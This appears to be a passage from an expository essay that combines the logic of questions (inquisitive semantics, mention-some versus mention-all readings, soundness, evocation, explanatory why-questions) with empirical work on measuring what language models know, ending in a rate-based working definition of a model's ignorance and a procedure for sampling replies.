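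Inquisitive semantics avoids the problem by defining a question's meaning as the set of information states that resolve it. Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen use this approach in *Inquisitive Semantics* to analyse statements and questions together. If a state resolves the question, so does any state with more information, and therefore fewer worlds. This property is called downward closure. Together, the resolving states must cover all the worlds, but they may overlap. An agent knows an answer if its information state is one of the resolving states and contains the actual world, since only truths can be known.

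A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are only two drugs to consider, amlodipine and lisinopril, and everyone takes for granted that at least one of them lowers blood pressure. This leaves three worlds:

- In world B, both drugs work. This is the actual world.
- In world A, only amlodipine works.
- In world L, only lisinopril works.

Suppose amlodipine and lisinopril both work in world B, only amlodipine works in world A, and only lisinopril works in world L. "Which of the two drugs work?" has a different exhaustive answer in each world, so its partition has three cells, {B}, {A} and {L}. "Name one that works" takes less information to resolve. The state {B, A}, which leaves open only worlds B and A, resolves it because amlodipine works in both. {B, L} resolves it because lisinopril works in both. Any subset of either state also resolves it, but {B, A, L} does not, because neither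 drug works in all three worlds.

No partition can represent the second question. A set of resolving states corresponds to a partition only if combining states that share a world always gives another resolving state. The states {B, A} and {B, L} share world B, but their combination, {B, A, L}, does not resolve the question.

Before inquisitive semantics, logicians tried to solve the problem by linking two worlds whenever the asker does not care about the difference between them. This works in the example, where B is linked to A and to L, but A and L are not linked to each other. Ivano Ciardelli and Floris Roelofsen showed that the method fails with three alternatives. Suppose there is a third drug, losartan, and exactly two of the three drugs work, which again gives three worlds. Any two of these worlds have a working drug in common, so someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two can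 name one. The method therefore links all three pairs, as it would for an asker who has nothing left to find out. But someone who has not ruled out any of the three worlds cannot name a drug that works. A set of information states can represent this question because it can include each pair of worlds without including all three together.

### One instance or the full list

The two questions about amlodipine and lisinopril correspond to two readings that a single question often has. On the mention-some reading, an answer has to give at least one instance. On the mention-all reading, it has to give all of them. The same information can leave an agent ignorant on one reading but not on the other:

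| Information state in world B | What the agent knows | Mention-some | Mention-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B, A, L} | At least one drug works | Ignorant | Ignorant |
| {B, A} | Amlodipine works | Knows an answer | Ignorant |
| {B} | Both drugs work | Knows an answer | Knows the answer |

Hintikka expressed a similar distinction in epistemic logic. Let Px mean that drug x works. On his existential reading, an agent knows which drugs work if some drug works and the agent knows that it does, ∃x(Px ∧ KPx). On his universal reading, the agent must know this about every drug that works, ∀x(Px → KPx).

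The universal reading requires less than Groenendijk and Stokhof do. Suppose the actual world is A, where only amlodipine works, and the agent's information state is {B, A}. The agent knows that amlodipine works, and since no other drug does, it knows of every working drug that it works. But it cannot rule out B, where lisinopril works too, so it does not know the exhaustive answer. Similarly, a model might list every correct drug and still not know that the list is complete. An assessor who wants the full list should specify whether the model must also reject the drugs that don't belong on it.

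Neither theory settles what to do about false beliefs held alongside a true one. Benjamin George (2013) describes two people, Janna and Rupert, who both know that the shop Newstopia sells Italian newspapers. Rupert also believes, wrongly, that PaperWorld sells them. George argues that Janna knows where one can buy an Italian newspaper, while Rupert, by the same standards, may not. His experiments with Jonathan Phillips support the view that false beliefs affect such judgements. But Janna and Rupert know the same facts about where to buy the newspaper, so a definition based only on what they know cannot distinguish between them. If a model names both amlodipine and paracetamol as drugs for high blood pressure, the assessor has to decide in advance whether the false answer cancels the true one, which would matter more to a patient than to someone running a quiz.

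The alternatives a question offers also matter. Jonathan Schaffer points out that if John knows the cat is on the mat, it seems to follow that he knows whether the cat is on the mat or in the garage, where the cat is, and what is on the mat. Schaffer thinks these are three different pieces of knowledge, because John may be able to exclude the garage without being able to exclude the attic. Likewise, a model that picks Canberra when asked whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney may have ruled out only Sydney. An assessor shouldn't treat success on a multiple-choice question as proof that the model can answer the open version.

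### Only sound questions leave something to be ignorant of

The question "Is England or France closer to Middle-earth?" is unsound, meaning that it has no true direct answer. Middle-earth is J. R. R. Tolkien's invention, so both direct answers are false. The earlier question about Sydney and Melbourne is unsound too. Nobody knows whether England or France is closer to Middle-earth, but this isn't ignorance, because there is no true answer to know.

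The general rule, that one can be ignorant only of the answer to a sound question, follows from the factivity of ignorance:

1. If an agent is ignorant of the answer to a question, there is some direct answer of which it is ignorant.
2. An agent can be ignorant only of what is true.
3. So if an agent is ignorant of the answer to a question, one of the question's direct answers is true, which means that the question is sound.

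The first premise is the doubtful one, because Abath's case of Sally may be a counterexample. Sally has the names of everyone at her talks but arguably does not know who attended. The conclusion does not depend on whether she knows, because her question has true answers either way, unlike the Middle-earth question, which has none.

Someone who seriously wonders about the distance to Middle-earth is still ignorant of a fact, which is that the place is fictional. An assessor can test separately whether someone knows this.

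Whether a question is sound sometimes depends on which replies count as direct answers. "Which drug cures the common cold?" is usually taken to presuppose that some drug does, so "None" corrects the question rather than answering it. Cordes (2021), in *Asking and Answering*, describes Roelofsen's alternative, on which such questions don't presuppose anything that rules out a negative answer. One can reply "Nowhere" to "Where is god?" without rejecting the question. On Roelofsen's account, the question about colds is sound, and a model that does not know there is no cure is ignorant of its answer. The usual account treats the model as ignorant only of the fact that there is no cure, but "None" is the reply to accept on both accounts.

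### When information raises a question

A question can be sound without there being any reason to ask it. Wiśniewski defined a relation called evocation to capture when a body of information gives rise to a question. The information evokes a question if it meets two conditions:

- It entails that the question has a true direct answer.
- It does not entail any particular direct answer.

"Someone stole the tarts" evokes "Who stole the tarts?" Whitcomb and Millson compare three questions that someone might ask after learning only that Fiona is smiling. This information evokes "Is Fiona happy?" It does not evoke "Is Fiona smiling?", because it contains the answer, or "Is the present king of France smiling?", because it doesn't establish that France has a king.

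Evocation is most useful to an assessor when a question comes with a text. Suppose a model reads a news report that the head of a company has resigned, and the assessor asks who the new head is. The report does not evoke this question, because the company may not have appointed anyone. If the report adds that the board has appointed a successor but does not name her, it evokes the question, and the model must answer from its own knowledge or say that the text doesn't give the name. If the report names her, the question tests only whether the model can find the name in the text.

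On the standard view, an agent is ignorant of the answer to any question its knowledge evokes, because that knowledge guarantees that the question is sound but does not supply an answer. An agent can also be ignorant of the answer to a question its knowledge does not evoke, as the earlier chess example shows. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, so they do not evoke the question, but a player who knows them can still be ignorant of the answer.

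Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb, in *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, face this problem because they defend the rule that wondering about a question is rational only if one's background information evokes it. If that information is what one knows, the rule makes it irrational to wonder whether a logical truth holds, however complicated it is. They reply that the rule describes an ideal, that people often have a good excuse for falling short of it, and that anyone who objects can replace "entails" with something weaker, such as "makes obvious". An assessor should choose a weaker version, since logical consequences that nobody has worked out don't help a model either.

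### Sorting the question

These distinctions give a procedure for sorting questions before testing a model. The assessor goes down the table and stops at the first class that fits:

| Class | How to recognize it | Example | What there is to be ignorant of |
|---|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | No direct answer is true | Is England or France closer to Middle-earth? | That the presupposition is false |
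| Underspecified | The answer depends on something the asker left out | Which continent is the most diverse? | The answer to each completed version |
| Unanswered by anyone | The question is sound, but nobody knows the answer | Can White force a win in chess? | The answer, and the fact that nobody knows it |
| Dependent on values | People who agree on all the facts could still disagree | Should an 85-year-old take a drug that prevents strokes but makes her dizzy? | The relevant facts, and what follows from given values |
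| Many correct answers | Several direct answers are true | Name a drug that lowers blood pressure | All the instances (mention-some) or any missing one (mention-all) |
| One correct answer | Exactly one direct answer is true | What is the capital of Australia? | That answer |

An assessor has to classify each interpretation of an underspecified question as a separate question. "Which continent is the most diverse?" might be about languages, religions or species, and one version may have a single correct answer while another has a false presupposition. The assessor can then either add the missing detail or accept any reply that states its interpretation and answers correctly under it. A model may also not know that the interpretations have different answers, and the assessor can test this separately.

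On the standard view, a model is ignorant of the answer to a question that nobody can answer, but no more ignorant than any expert. In practice, testing whether the model knows that nobody can answer the question is more useful, because that test has a known correct answer.

Ethicists disagree about whether questions that depend on values have true direct answers, and testing a language model won't settle that. The assessor can instead test the relevant facts, such as how much the drug reduces the risk of a stroke and how often dizziness leads to a fall. The assessor can also add the values to the question, for example by saying that the patient cares most about living at home. The question then often has one or more correct answers.

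In *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions*, Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) sort questions more simply, by imagining an oracle that knows everything. A question is incomplete if the oracle gives no answer, and ambiguous if it gives more than one. But these definitions group together questions that an assessor needs to distinguish. The Middle-earth question would count as incomplete because the oracle has no answer to it, even though no extra detail would help. The request for a drug is clear, but it would count as ambiguous because the oracle has many answers to it.

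### Where several valid answers come from

Kirsten and colleagues developed their framework to measure epistemic diversity, by which they mean the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available. They leave the standard of validity to the task. Factual answers must be correct, proofs must follow the rules of mathematics, and answers to normative questions may depend on values or social norms. Their two criteria, specification and the size of the answer set, are also the two sources of multiple valid answers, and together they give four classes:

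| | Finite answer set | Infinite answer set |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Which continent is the most diverse? | Why do people lie? |
| Correctly specified | List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025 | Write a poem about AI |

If a question has finitely many answers, an assessor can compare a model's answers with a list, but if it has infinitely many, the assessor has to group them into types, such as strategies for proving a theorem.

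The framework doesn't distinguish between mention-some and mention-all, which leads to some odd results. The request for Nobel Prize winners has several correct entries but only one correct list, so in one sense it has a single answer. The framework also classifies "Write a short story about a well-known chemist" as underspecified because it doesn't specify which chemist. On a mention-some reading, nothing is missing, since any well-known chemist will do.

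To see how common such questions are, the researchers took 500 English questions, each 15 to 100 characters long, that people had put to GPT-4 models, and had GPT-4o classify them. GPT-4o classified 377 of them (75%) as having more than one valid answer, and more than 75% as underspecified. These figures are probably too high for questions in general, because short questions tend to leave things out. The instructions to GPT-4o also defined a question with several valid answers as one to which "different people could provide different answers", which is also true of hard factual questions with only one correct answer.

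The framework measures diversity by coverage, the number of valid answers a model gives. A model is narrow if its coverage falls below a threshold that depends on the task. The researchers asked ten models to name or write about well-known people in six professions, and used lists from Wikipedia as a stand-in for all the valid answers. Together the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on each list. Coverage depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Ten separate runs of the same prompt gave an average of 2.9 different valid names. Ten replies gave 8.2 when the researchers kept asking for a different person in the same conversation, and 7.8 when they started a new conversation each time and told the model to avoid the names already given. A model that always writes about Einstein may therefore still know of other physicists, and whether it does is the relevant issue on a mention-all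 reading.

### Conditions for answering an open "why" question

The question "Why did the Western Roman Empire fall?" is underspecified, and its acceptable answers can't all be listed. The solution is to specify the question fully and then judge answers by the conditions a good one must meet, rather than against a list.

Bas van Fraassen (1980) analyses a why-question into three parts: the topic, which is the fact to be explained; the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives; and the relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the asker wants, such as a cause, a purpose or a justification. A direct answer says that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that a further statement, offered as the reason, is true.

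The contrast class can change the answer. Mark Risjord gives the example of Art, who is a vegan, is allergic to chocolate, and has fruit for dessert. Art had fruit rather than ice cream because he is a vegan, but he had fruit rather than chocolate because of his allergy. Risjord uses the example to reply to critics who say that contrast classes are unnecessary because "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" If eating only fruit implies eating neither ice cream nor chocolate, then "fruit and not ice cream" and "fruit and not chocolate" describe the same situation, and the two questions would have to have the same answer.

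For Rome, an assessor might complete the question like this:

- Topic: the Western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century.
- Contrast: the Eastern Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century.
- Relevance: the asker wants causes.

The topic is true and the alternative is false, since the eastern empire lasted until 1453. But in van Fraassen's theory, the question also presupposes that there is a relevant reason. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis and only one, John, develops paresis, a late complication. If chance alone decides who develops it, there is no answer to why John did and the other nine did not, although there is an answer to why he did and two people without syphilis did not, since only he had the disease. The question about Rome would also be unsound if the west fell and the east survived only by luck. Most historians think there were causes, so the assessor can go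 on.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that van Fraassen puts so few limits on relevance that almost anything could answer almost any why-question. An assessor can meet this objection by stating the limits. Van Fraassen's own criteria for judging an answer are how likely it is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether other answers make it irrelevant. Adding a requirement about causes gives four conditions:

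1. The factual claims in the reply are true.
2. The reply names something that helped to cause the collapse, and explains how.
3. The cause was absent or weaker in the east.
4. No better-supported cause makes it irrelevant.

The second condition excludes facts that are only evidence for the collapse. Sylvain Bromberger's example is a 40-foot pole with a taut 50-foot wire running from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. One can calculate the pole's height from the wire's length and position, but the wire does not explain why the pole is that tall.

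| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| The Vandals took Carthage in 439, and without African taxes the western government could not pay for its army. | Acceptable: the east kept Egypt, its richest source of revenue |
| The Visigoths deposed the last western emperor in 410. | Fails condition 1 |
| Odoacer, who took power in Italy in 476, called himself king and not emperor. | Fails condition 2: this is a sign of the collapse |
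| Christianity made Romans less willing to fight. | Fails condition 3 unless the reply explains why it did not do the same in the east |
| Odoacer's soldiers rebelled in 476. | Fails condition 4 if the west had already lost the means to survive such a revolt |

The results change if the asker instead wants to know why the western provinces broke away for good in the fifth century but not in the third-century crisis. When the third condition is adapted to compare the two centuries, the reply about Christianity meets it, because emperors began to favour the religion only in the fourth century. It may still fail the second condition. The reply about Carthage passes again, since the empire kept North Africa in the third century, but the remark about Egypt no longer supports it.

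In inquisitive semantics, a state resolves the completed question when it establishes at least one acceptable explanation. This is a mention-some reading without a list, so a model is ignorant of the answer only if it knows no explanation that meets the conditions. The fourth condition complicates this, because a historian who learns more may discover that an explanation was irrelevant, whereas in inquisitive semantics adding information can never stop a state from resolving a question. The assessor should therefore apply the conditions using a fixed body of evidence, such as the main scholarly histories published by a certain date. Where those histories disagree about a cause, a reply that accurately gives either side's explanation should pass, because otherwise the test would measure agreement with the marker.

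## Stating a test for a system whose answers vary

The formula for ignorance of a fact, p ∧ ¬Kp, contains the knowledge operator K. Nobody can inspect the set of worlds that a language model leaves open, so to apply the formula to a model, an assessor must replace K with something observable. The only thing available is a distribution over replies. The logic allows this substitution because Fan studies ignorance in its own right, without first settling what knowledge is. The substitute does not have to behave exactly like K, since K has properties, such as closure, that no real agent's knowledge has.

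### What can stand in for knowledge

In machine learning, the usual substitute is confidence. According to *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026), the field mostly treats ignorance as uncertainty about things the system represents, which leaves out false assumptions and anything the system does not represent. By that definition, a model that is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia would not count as ignorant of the capital. A usable substitute therefore has to account for whether the answers are true.

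Under the most generous test, a model knows an answer if some prompt gets the model to produce it. This suits cases where a hint brings out a fact that a plain question does not. But some prompts contain the answer, and even without them, a model that guesses will produce the answer if asked often enough. A model that picks a day of the year at random whenever it is asked for a person's birthday has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 replies, so under this test hardly any model would be ignorant of any birthday.

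Another possible test uses the training data instead of the replies. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, call a question answerable if a document in the model's pretraining data contains the information needed to answer it. They used Pythia, a model whose developers published its training text. For each of about 51,000 trivia questions, they searched that text for documents containing both the question's keywords and an accepted answer. They then had another language model judge whether any of those documents was enough to answer the question. If none was, they checked the ten documents closest to the question in meaning. The judging model agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

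Kusuma and colleagues use the results to criticize a criterion from Cheng and colleagues (2024), who treat a question as unanswerable for a model unless the model gets it right every time. Of the questions this criterion classes as unanswerable, 94.7% had an answer in the training data. But so did about 94.7% of all the questions in their test set (10,672 of 11,266), so the figure may show only that whether a question meets the criterion is unrelated to whether its answer is in the training data.

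The training-data criterion is a poor test of ignorance. A model may retain nothing usable from a document it saw once, just as people forget most of what they read. Outsiders can rarely apply the criterion, because few developers of leading models publish their training text. It is more useful for explaining ignorance that an assessor has already found. If the answer was in the data, the model either did not retain it or cannot recall it, and adding one more document may not help.

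A stricter approach is to ask of a model what philosophers ask of a person. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge to language models and suggests ways to test for them:

- True belief, where the model must also believe what follows from the statement.
- Justified true belief.
- Knowledge as a basic state, which cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions.
- True belief that comes from intellectual virtue.
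- True belief that leads to accurate predictions.

The paper also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they prefer and whether language models can be said to know anything. Such a survey can clarify what experts mean by "know", but it can't determine which definition an assessor should test. Some of the five definitions are much easier to test than others. An assessor can test for true belief by asking for the capital of Australia and then whether Sydney is the capital, since the first answer implies the second. It is much less clear what would count as intellectual virtue in a language model.

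*Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (Jacomy and Borra, 2024) comes closest to turning a philosophical definition of knowledge, justified true belief, into a behavioural test. Under this test, a model knows an answer if the answer is true, the model asserts it as true, and the model gives the same answer however the question is worded. The assertion counts as belief, and the consistency counts as justification because it makes a lucky answer unlikely.

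To apply this, they asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, using 32 wordings that differed only in details such as "date" or "day". They kept randomness as low as the settings allowed and measured consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen replies gave the same date. GPT-4, tested in July 2023, did best, with an average consistency of 70.5%. Overall, 54.4% of its replies were correct, but when all 32 replies agreed, they were correct 90.8% of the time. It gave 24 February 1955 every time for Steve Jobs, so by this definition it knew his birthday.

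These models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but the definition has two weaknesses that don't depend on the model. First, consistency is sometimes a poor justification. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave the same date under all 32 wordings for 20 people but was right about only one person. Second, the standard is too strict. A model that gives the right birthday in 31 of 32 replies fails it, even though nobody would attribute that result to luck.

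### KScope's five statuses

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, describe what a model knows about a question by its most probable answers, which they call modes. If several answers share the highest probability, each of them is a mode. Consistency depends on how many modes there are, and correctness on whether the correct answer is one of them. Suppose the possible replies to the question about Australia's capital are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne:

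| Status | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | Only the correct answer | Canberra |
| Conflicting correct | Several answers, but not all, including the correct one | Canberra and Sydney |
| Absent | All the answers | Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne |
| Conflicting wrong | Several answers, but not the correct one | Sydney and Melbourne |
| Consistent wrong | One wrong answer | Sydney |

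A single measure of spread, such as entropy, cannot separate these statuses. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the distribution has two modes, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give it one, but the entropy is about 1.37 bits in both cases.

The researchers estimate the probabilities from 100 replies to 20 paraphrases of the question, and they group open-ended replies by meaning. They then run a series of statistical tests:

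1. If significantly more than half the replies are invalid, for example because the model refuses to answer, its knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid replies do not differ significantly from an even spread over all the answers, its knowledge is absent.
3. Otherwise, the tests remove improbable answers until two are left. If the tests can't separate any answers from the rest, the model's knowledge is again absent.
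4. If one of the two remaining answers is significantly more common than the other, the model's knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Xiao and colleagues applied the tests to nine open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using two sets of medical questions and two of general questions. The models had consistent knowledge, right or wrong, more often than conflicting knowledge. When it was conflicting, the correct answer was usually one of the modes. Within each family, larger models had consistent correct knowledge more often, and supplying a text that contained the answer made such knowledge more common in every model.

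The names of the statuses can mislead. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 100 times and replies "Canberra" 50 times, "Sydney" 30 times and "Melbourne" 20 times. KScope's tests classify this as consistent correct knowledge, because Canberra is significantly more common than Sydney, yet half the replies are wrong. The status also depends on the number of samples. If a model replies "Canberra" six times in ten, and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" twice each, the tests find no significant difference from an even spread and classify its knowledge as absent. With the same proportions in 100 replies, they classify it as consistent and correct.

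KScope assumes one correct answer, which is a more serious problem for semi-open questions. Suppose a model is asked to name a blood-pressure drug and answers amlodipine, lisinopril and losartan equally often. Each answer is then a mode, so KScope classifies the model's knowledge as absent, even though all three answers are correct.

### A working definition

Philosophers have defined ignorance of a question for people, and computer scientists have defined knowledge for models, but the two lines of work have had little contact. The definition below is reconstructed from both. It takes soundness and resolving answers from the logic of questions, and repeated testing from Jacomy and Borra and from KScope, but it does not appear in this form in any of these sources.

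> A language model is ignorant of the answer to a question if the question is sound and the model gives resolving answers at a rate below a stated threshold, across a stated range of wordings and samples.

In symbols, let W be the set of wordings and let P(w) be the probability that the model's reply to wording w resolves the question. The rate r is the average over the wordings:

r = (1 / |W|) × Σ P(w), summed over every w in W

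When the question is sound, the model is ignorant if r is below the threshold θ. If r is at or above θ, the model is not ignorant under the stated conditions. An unsound question has no answer, so the model cannot be ignorant of one.

The assessor also has to state the model's version, its temperature, any instructions it receives, and whether it can search the web or reason step by step before replying. These conditions can change the verdict. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that strong models could recall only with step-by-step reasoning, so whether a model is ignorant of such a fact may depend on whether it can reason before answering.

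The threshold depends on what the answer is for. A rate of 0.8 may be enough for a pub quiz, but a pharmacist checking doses would want a rate much closer to 1. The threshold must also be well above the rate expected from guessing. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a rate of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would be useless.

When the model declines to answer, its reply does not resolve the question, so it lowers the rate. The assessor should report how many times the model declined. If it declined for safety reasons, a low rate is not good evidence of ignorance.

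Replacing K with a rate creates a difficulty when a question has several correct answers. On Hintikka's existential reading, an agent knows which drugs work if it knows of at least one particular drug that works. If "knows" meant "names in at least 80% of replies", a model that divides its replies evenly among three correct drugs would count as ignorant, because it names each one only a third of the time. The working definition avoids this by counting all resolving answers together. Every reply from this model names a drug that works, so r is 1.

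The definition is closest to the standard view of ignorance, because one lucky true answer is not enough to pass. It omits the normative view's further requirement that the ignorance be a defect.

### Applying the definition to different questions

The definition applies to every sound question, but what a reply has to do to resolve the question depends on the reading:

| Kind of question | What to measure in a reply | When the reply resolves the question |
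|---|---|---|
| Mention-some | Whether it gives a true instance | It gives at least one |
| Mention-all | Coverage and precision | Both reach a stated level |
| Open | The share of the stated conditions that it meets | It meets every condition that the assessor has marked as necessary |

For a mention-some question, r is the share of replies that give a true instance, subject to the assessor's rule for replies that also give a false one.

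For a mention-all question, coverage is the share of the correct instances that the reply lists, and precision is the share of the listed instances that are correct. Austria, for example, borders eight countries. If a model lists six of them and wrongly adds Poland, its coverage is 6/8, or 0.75, and its precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. Both measures are necessary because a reply could get perfect coverage by listing every country in Europe, or perfect precision by listing only Germany.

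The assessor should calculate these figures for each reply before combining replies. Suppose one reply omits only Liechtenstein and another omits only Slovakia. Together they cover all eight countries, but neither gives the full list. Combined coverage is still worth reporting, because a country missing from every reply is the most likely gap in what the model knows. For long lists, the assessor should also state whether the test allows follow-up requests for more instances. In the experiments by Kirsten and colleagues, models named almost three times as many people when the researchers kept asking for a different one.

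For an open question, the assessor checks each reply against the conditions for a good answer. The question about why the western empire fell had four, including a contrast with the east. Suppose that 14 of 20 replies meet all four and the other six lack only the contrast. The average share of conditions met is 0.925, but r is only 0.7, because a reply must meet all four conditions to count as correct. With a threshold of 0.8, the model is ignorant of the answer. The average is still useful because it shows that the replies that fall short are mostly right.

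Some open questions have conditions that are desirable but not necessary. If a model is asked to explain to a schoolchild why Rome fell, a good answer might be short and avoid technical terms, but a long one would still explain why Rome fell. These conditions should not affect whether we judge the model ignorant, because it can fail to meet them and still know everything the question asks about.

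### Hard cases

The criteria disagree most about models that are right only some of the time. The table applies three of the criteria to three such models and to one that is always wrong. The working definition uses a threshold of 0.8, and the KScope results assume enough samples for its tests to detect the differences.

| Case | r | Working definition | Correct under some prompt | KScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
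| The model picks Canberra or Sydney at random, never Melbourne | 0.5 | Ignorant | Knows | Conflicting correct |
| It gives 20 different birthdays equally often, one of them correct | 0.05 | Ignorant | Knows | Absent |
| It replies "Canberra" under one wording in 20 and "Sydney" under the rest | 0.05 | Ignorant | Knows | Consistent wrong |
| It replies "Sydney" every time | 0 | Ignorant | Ignorant, unless another prompt helps | Consistent wrong |

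A model that guesses between two cities will be right half the time, so an assessor who asks only once has an even chance of mistaking the guess for knowledge. If the assessor collects 20 independent replies, the model has about a 0.6% chance of reaching the threshold of 16 correct.

Repeating a question does not help when a model is right by luck every time. A model that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question will correctly answer "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" in every run and under almost any wording. Its rate is 1, so it passes under both the working definition and Jacomy and Borra's. The assessor can catch this by including versions whose correct answer is "no", such as "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" If half the questions are of this kind, a model that always answers "yes" will get only half of them all right.

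One correct reply in twenty may indicate partial information. Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT when the singer Jon Micah Sumrall was born, and it gave a different date each time. The dates they list are all within three years of the true one, 13 October 1980. The model was ignorant of his birthday but may well have been able to say roughly how old he was. The assessor can record this partial information by treating "When was he born, to within five years?" as a separate question.

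A model may answer correctly under only one wording because that wording gives the answer away. "Which planned city in the Australian Capital Territory is the capital of Australia?" contains clues that the plain question lacks, so it doesn't belong in the same range of wordings. If the wording adds no information, the model's ability to answer depends on an irrelevant detail of phrasing, and most users won't use that wording. In both cases, the model is ignorant across the stated range. The assessor should report the rate for each wording as well as the average, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every wording works 80% of the time or that four out of five always work.

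Two questions can be about the same fact without being rewordings of each other. "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" have different direct answers. A model that gets only the first right is ignorant only of the answer to the second.

A model that steadily gives a false answer is ignorant under the working definition, and also under the standard and new views, even though its replies show no sign of doubt. When GPT-4 gave the same birth date under all 32 wordings, it was still wrong about one time in ten. For a developer, the difference between a steady false answer and scattered ones matters more than the shared label, because the remedies may differ. Xiao and colleagues found that similar features of a text helped models reach the correct answer in most of the other statuses, but different features helped when a model was consistently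 wrong.

### Whether a language model can be ignorant at all

Some philosophers would reject the question the definition is meant to settle. A stone doesn't know the capital of Australia, but it would be strange to call it ignorant. If language models can't know anything, perhaps they can't be ignorant either.

Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that the traditional concept of knowledge fits language models poorly. He holds that believing something means committing to its truth while uncertain about it, and that it is hard to attribute either the commitment or the hesitation to a model. Models also have no independent way to check the claims in their training texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds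 of intentions, and that it is implausible that models have them. If that is right, a model that produces "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has not made a statement, so it has not given a true answer.

The usual reply is that calling a model ignorant describes its dispositions, just as calling a glass fragile describes what would happen if someone dropped it. A model can have such dispositions even if it has nothing like beliefs. Broersen himself defends a practical version of this reply. People readily say that a book contains knowledge, though a book has no beliefs, and he thinks we have to treat a chatbot's answers as its knowledge if we want to assess it as something to talk to. Jacomy and Borra define a model's beliefs as whatever it asserts as true in its output, which also avoids any assumption about its mental life.

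The argument about meaning has a similar answer. An assessor can check whether a person who reads the reply as ordinary English would learn Australia's capital, without deciding whether the model means anything by "Canberra". Similarly, one can check a computer-generated railway timetable for mistakes without asking whether the software intended to communicate anything.

A stone also gives resolving answers at a rate of zero, yet it is not ignorant. The natural explanation is that the term applies only to systems that can answer questions of the relevant kind. FLAN-T5, one of the models in Jacomy and Borra's test, may not meet this condition. It gave no correct birth dates, and the researchers could extract a date from very few of its replies. If it could not do the task at all, the test provides little evidence about which birthdays it had learned. An assessor can check for this by including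 a few questions of the same form about very famous people.

A system's dispositions also don't show what produces its answers. A program that looks up stored replies could have the same dispositions as a model that has learned something more general. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which depends on the causal structure behind a system's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If she is right, saying that models know things is more than a convenient way of speaking. The working definition does not depend on whether she is right, but someone who wants to repair a model's ignorance would need to understand its causes.

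Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge in his practical sense but claims that they do not act on it. A chatbot can state the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move, or apologize for a mistake and immediately repeat it. He asks us to imagine a model whose training texts state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games. It would recite the false rules but play by the true ones, with nothing to signal the conflict. He concludes that when an ordinary chatbot's behaviour agrees with what it says, it does so only because the people who wrote its training texts acted on what they knew, and that more training would hide the disconnect without removing it.

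The thought experiment shows that learning to predict the next token does not guarantee a connection between stated knowledge and behaviour, but it leaves open whether training on ordinary texts can produce one. A model also computes each token from the preceding text, including what it has written itself, so a rule that it writes down before a move can affect the move.

Even if Broersen is right, an assessor can still test whether a model is ignorant of an answer. He makes an exception for telling the truth, where the knowledge and the behaviour are the same thing, and the working definition concerns only whether the model gives true answers. His claim does limit what an assessor can infer from a pass. A model may answer "Is lisinopril safe in pregnancy?" correctly every time and still recommend lisinopril when asked to write a treatment plan for a pregnant patient, so an assessor who cares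 about treatment plans has to test them directly.

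## Sampling answers and reading the spread

The working definition depends on r, the rate at which a model's replies resolve the question. A single reply is poor evidence of a rate, so an assessor has to sample many replies and look at how they are distributed. Most research has focused on their spread, because anyone can measure it without knowing the correct answer. But replies can vary because the model is ignorant or because the question has many good answers, and they can agree because the model knows the answer or because it repeats the same mistake.

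### Drawing and grouping the answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, the temperature, the instructions and any tools.
2. Write several wordings of the question that add no information to it.
3. Draw the same number of replies to each wording, each in a new conversation.
4. Group the replies that mean the same.
5. Measure the spread, and count the replies that resolve the question.

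The sampling temperature can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75 and "Sydney" 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.90, and at 2 it falls to about 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, the model passes only at 0.5. An assessor who cares about what users will read should use the temperature that users get.

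Sampling each answer in a new conversation matters because a model with its earlier replies in context may repeat or avoid them. The replies would then no longer be independent draws from one distribution.

For step 4, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a test that many later researchers have adopted. Two replies mean the same if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital. They used a small classifier to judge entailment and checked it against 300 replies they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

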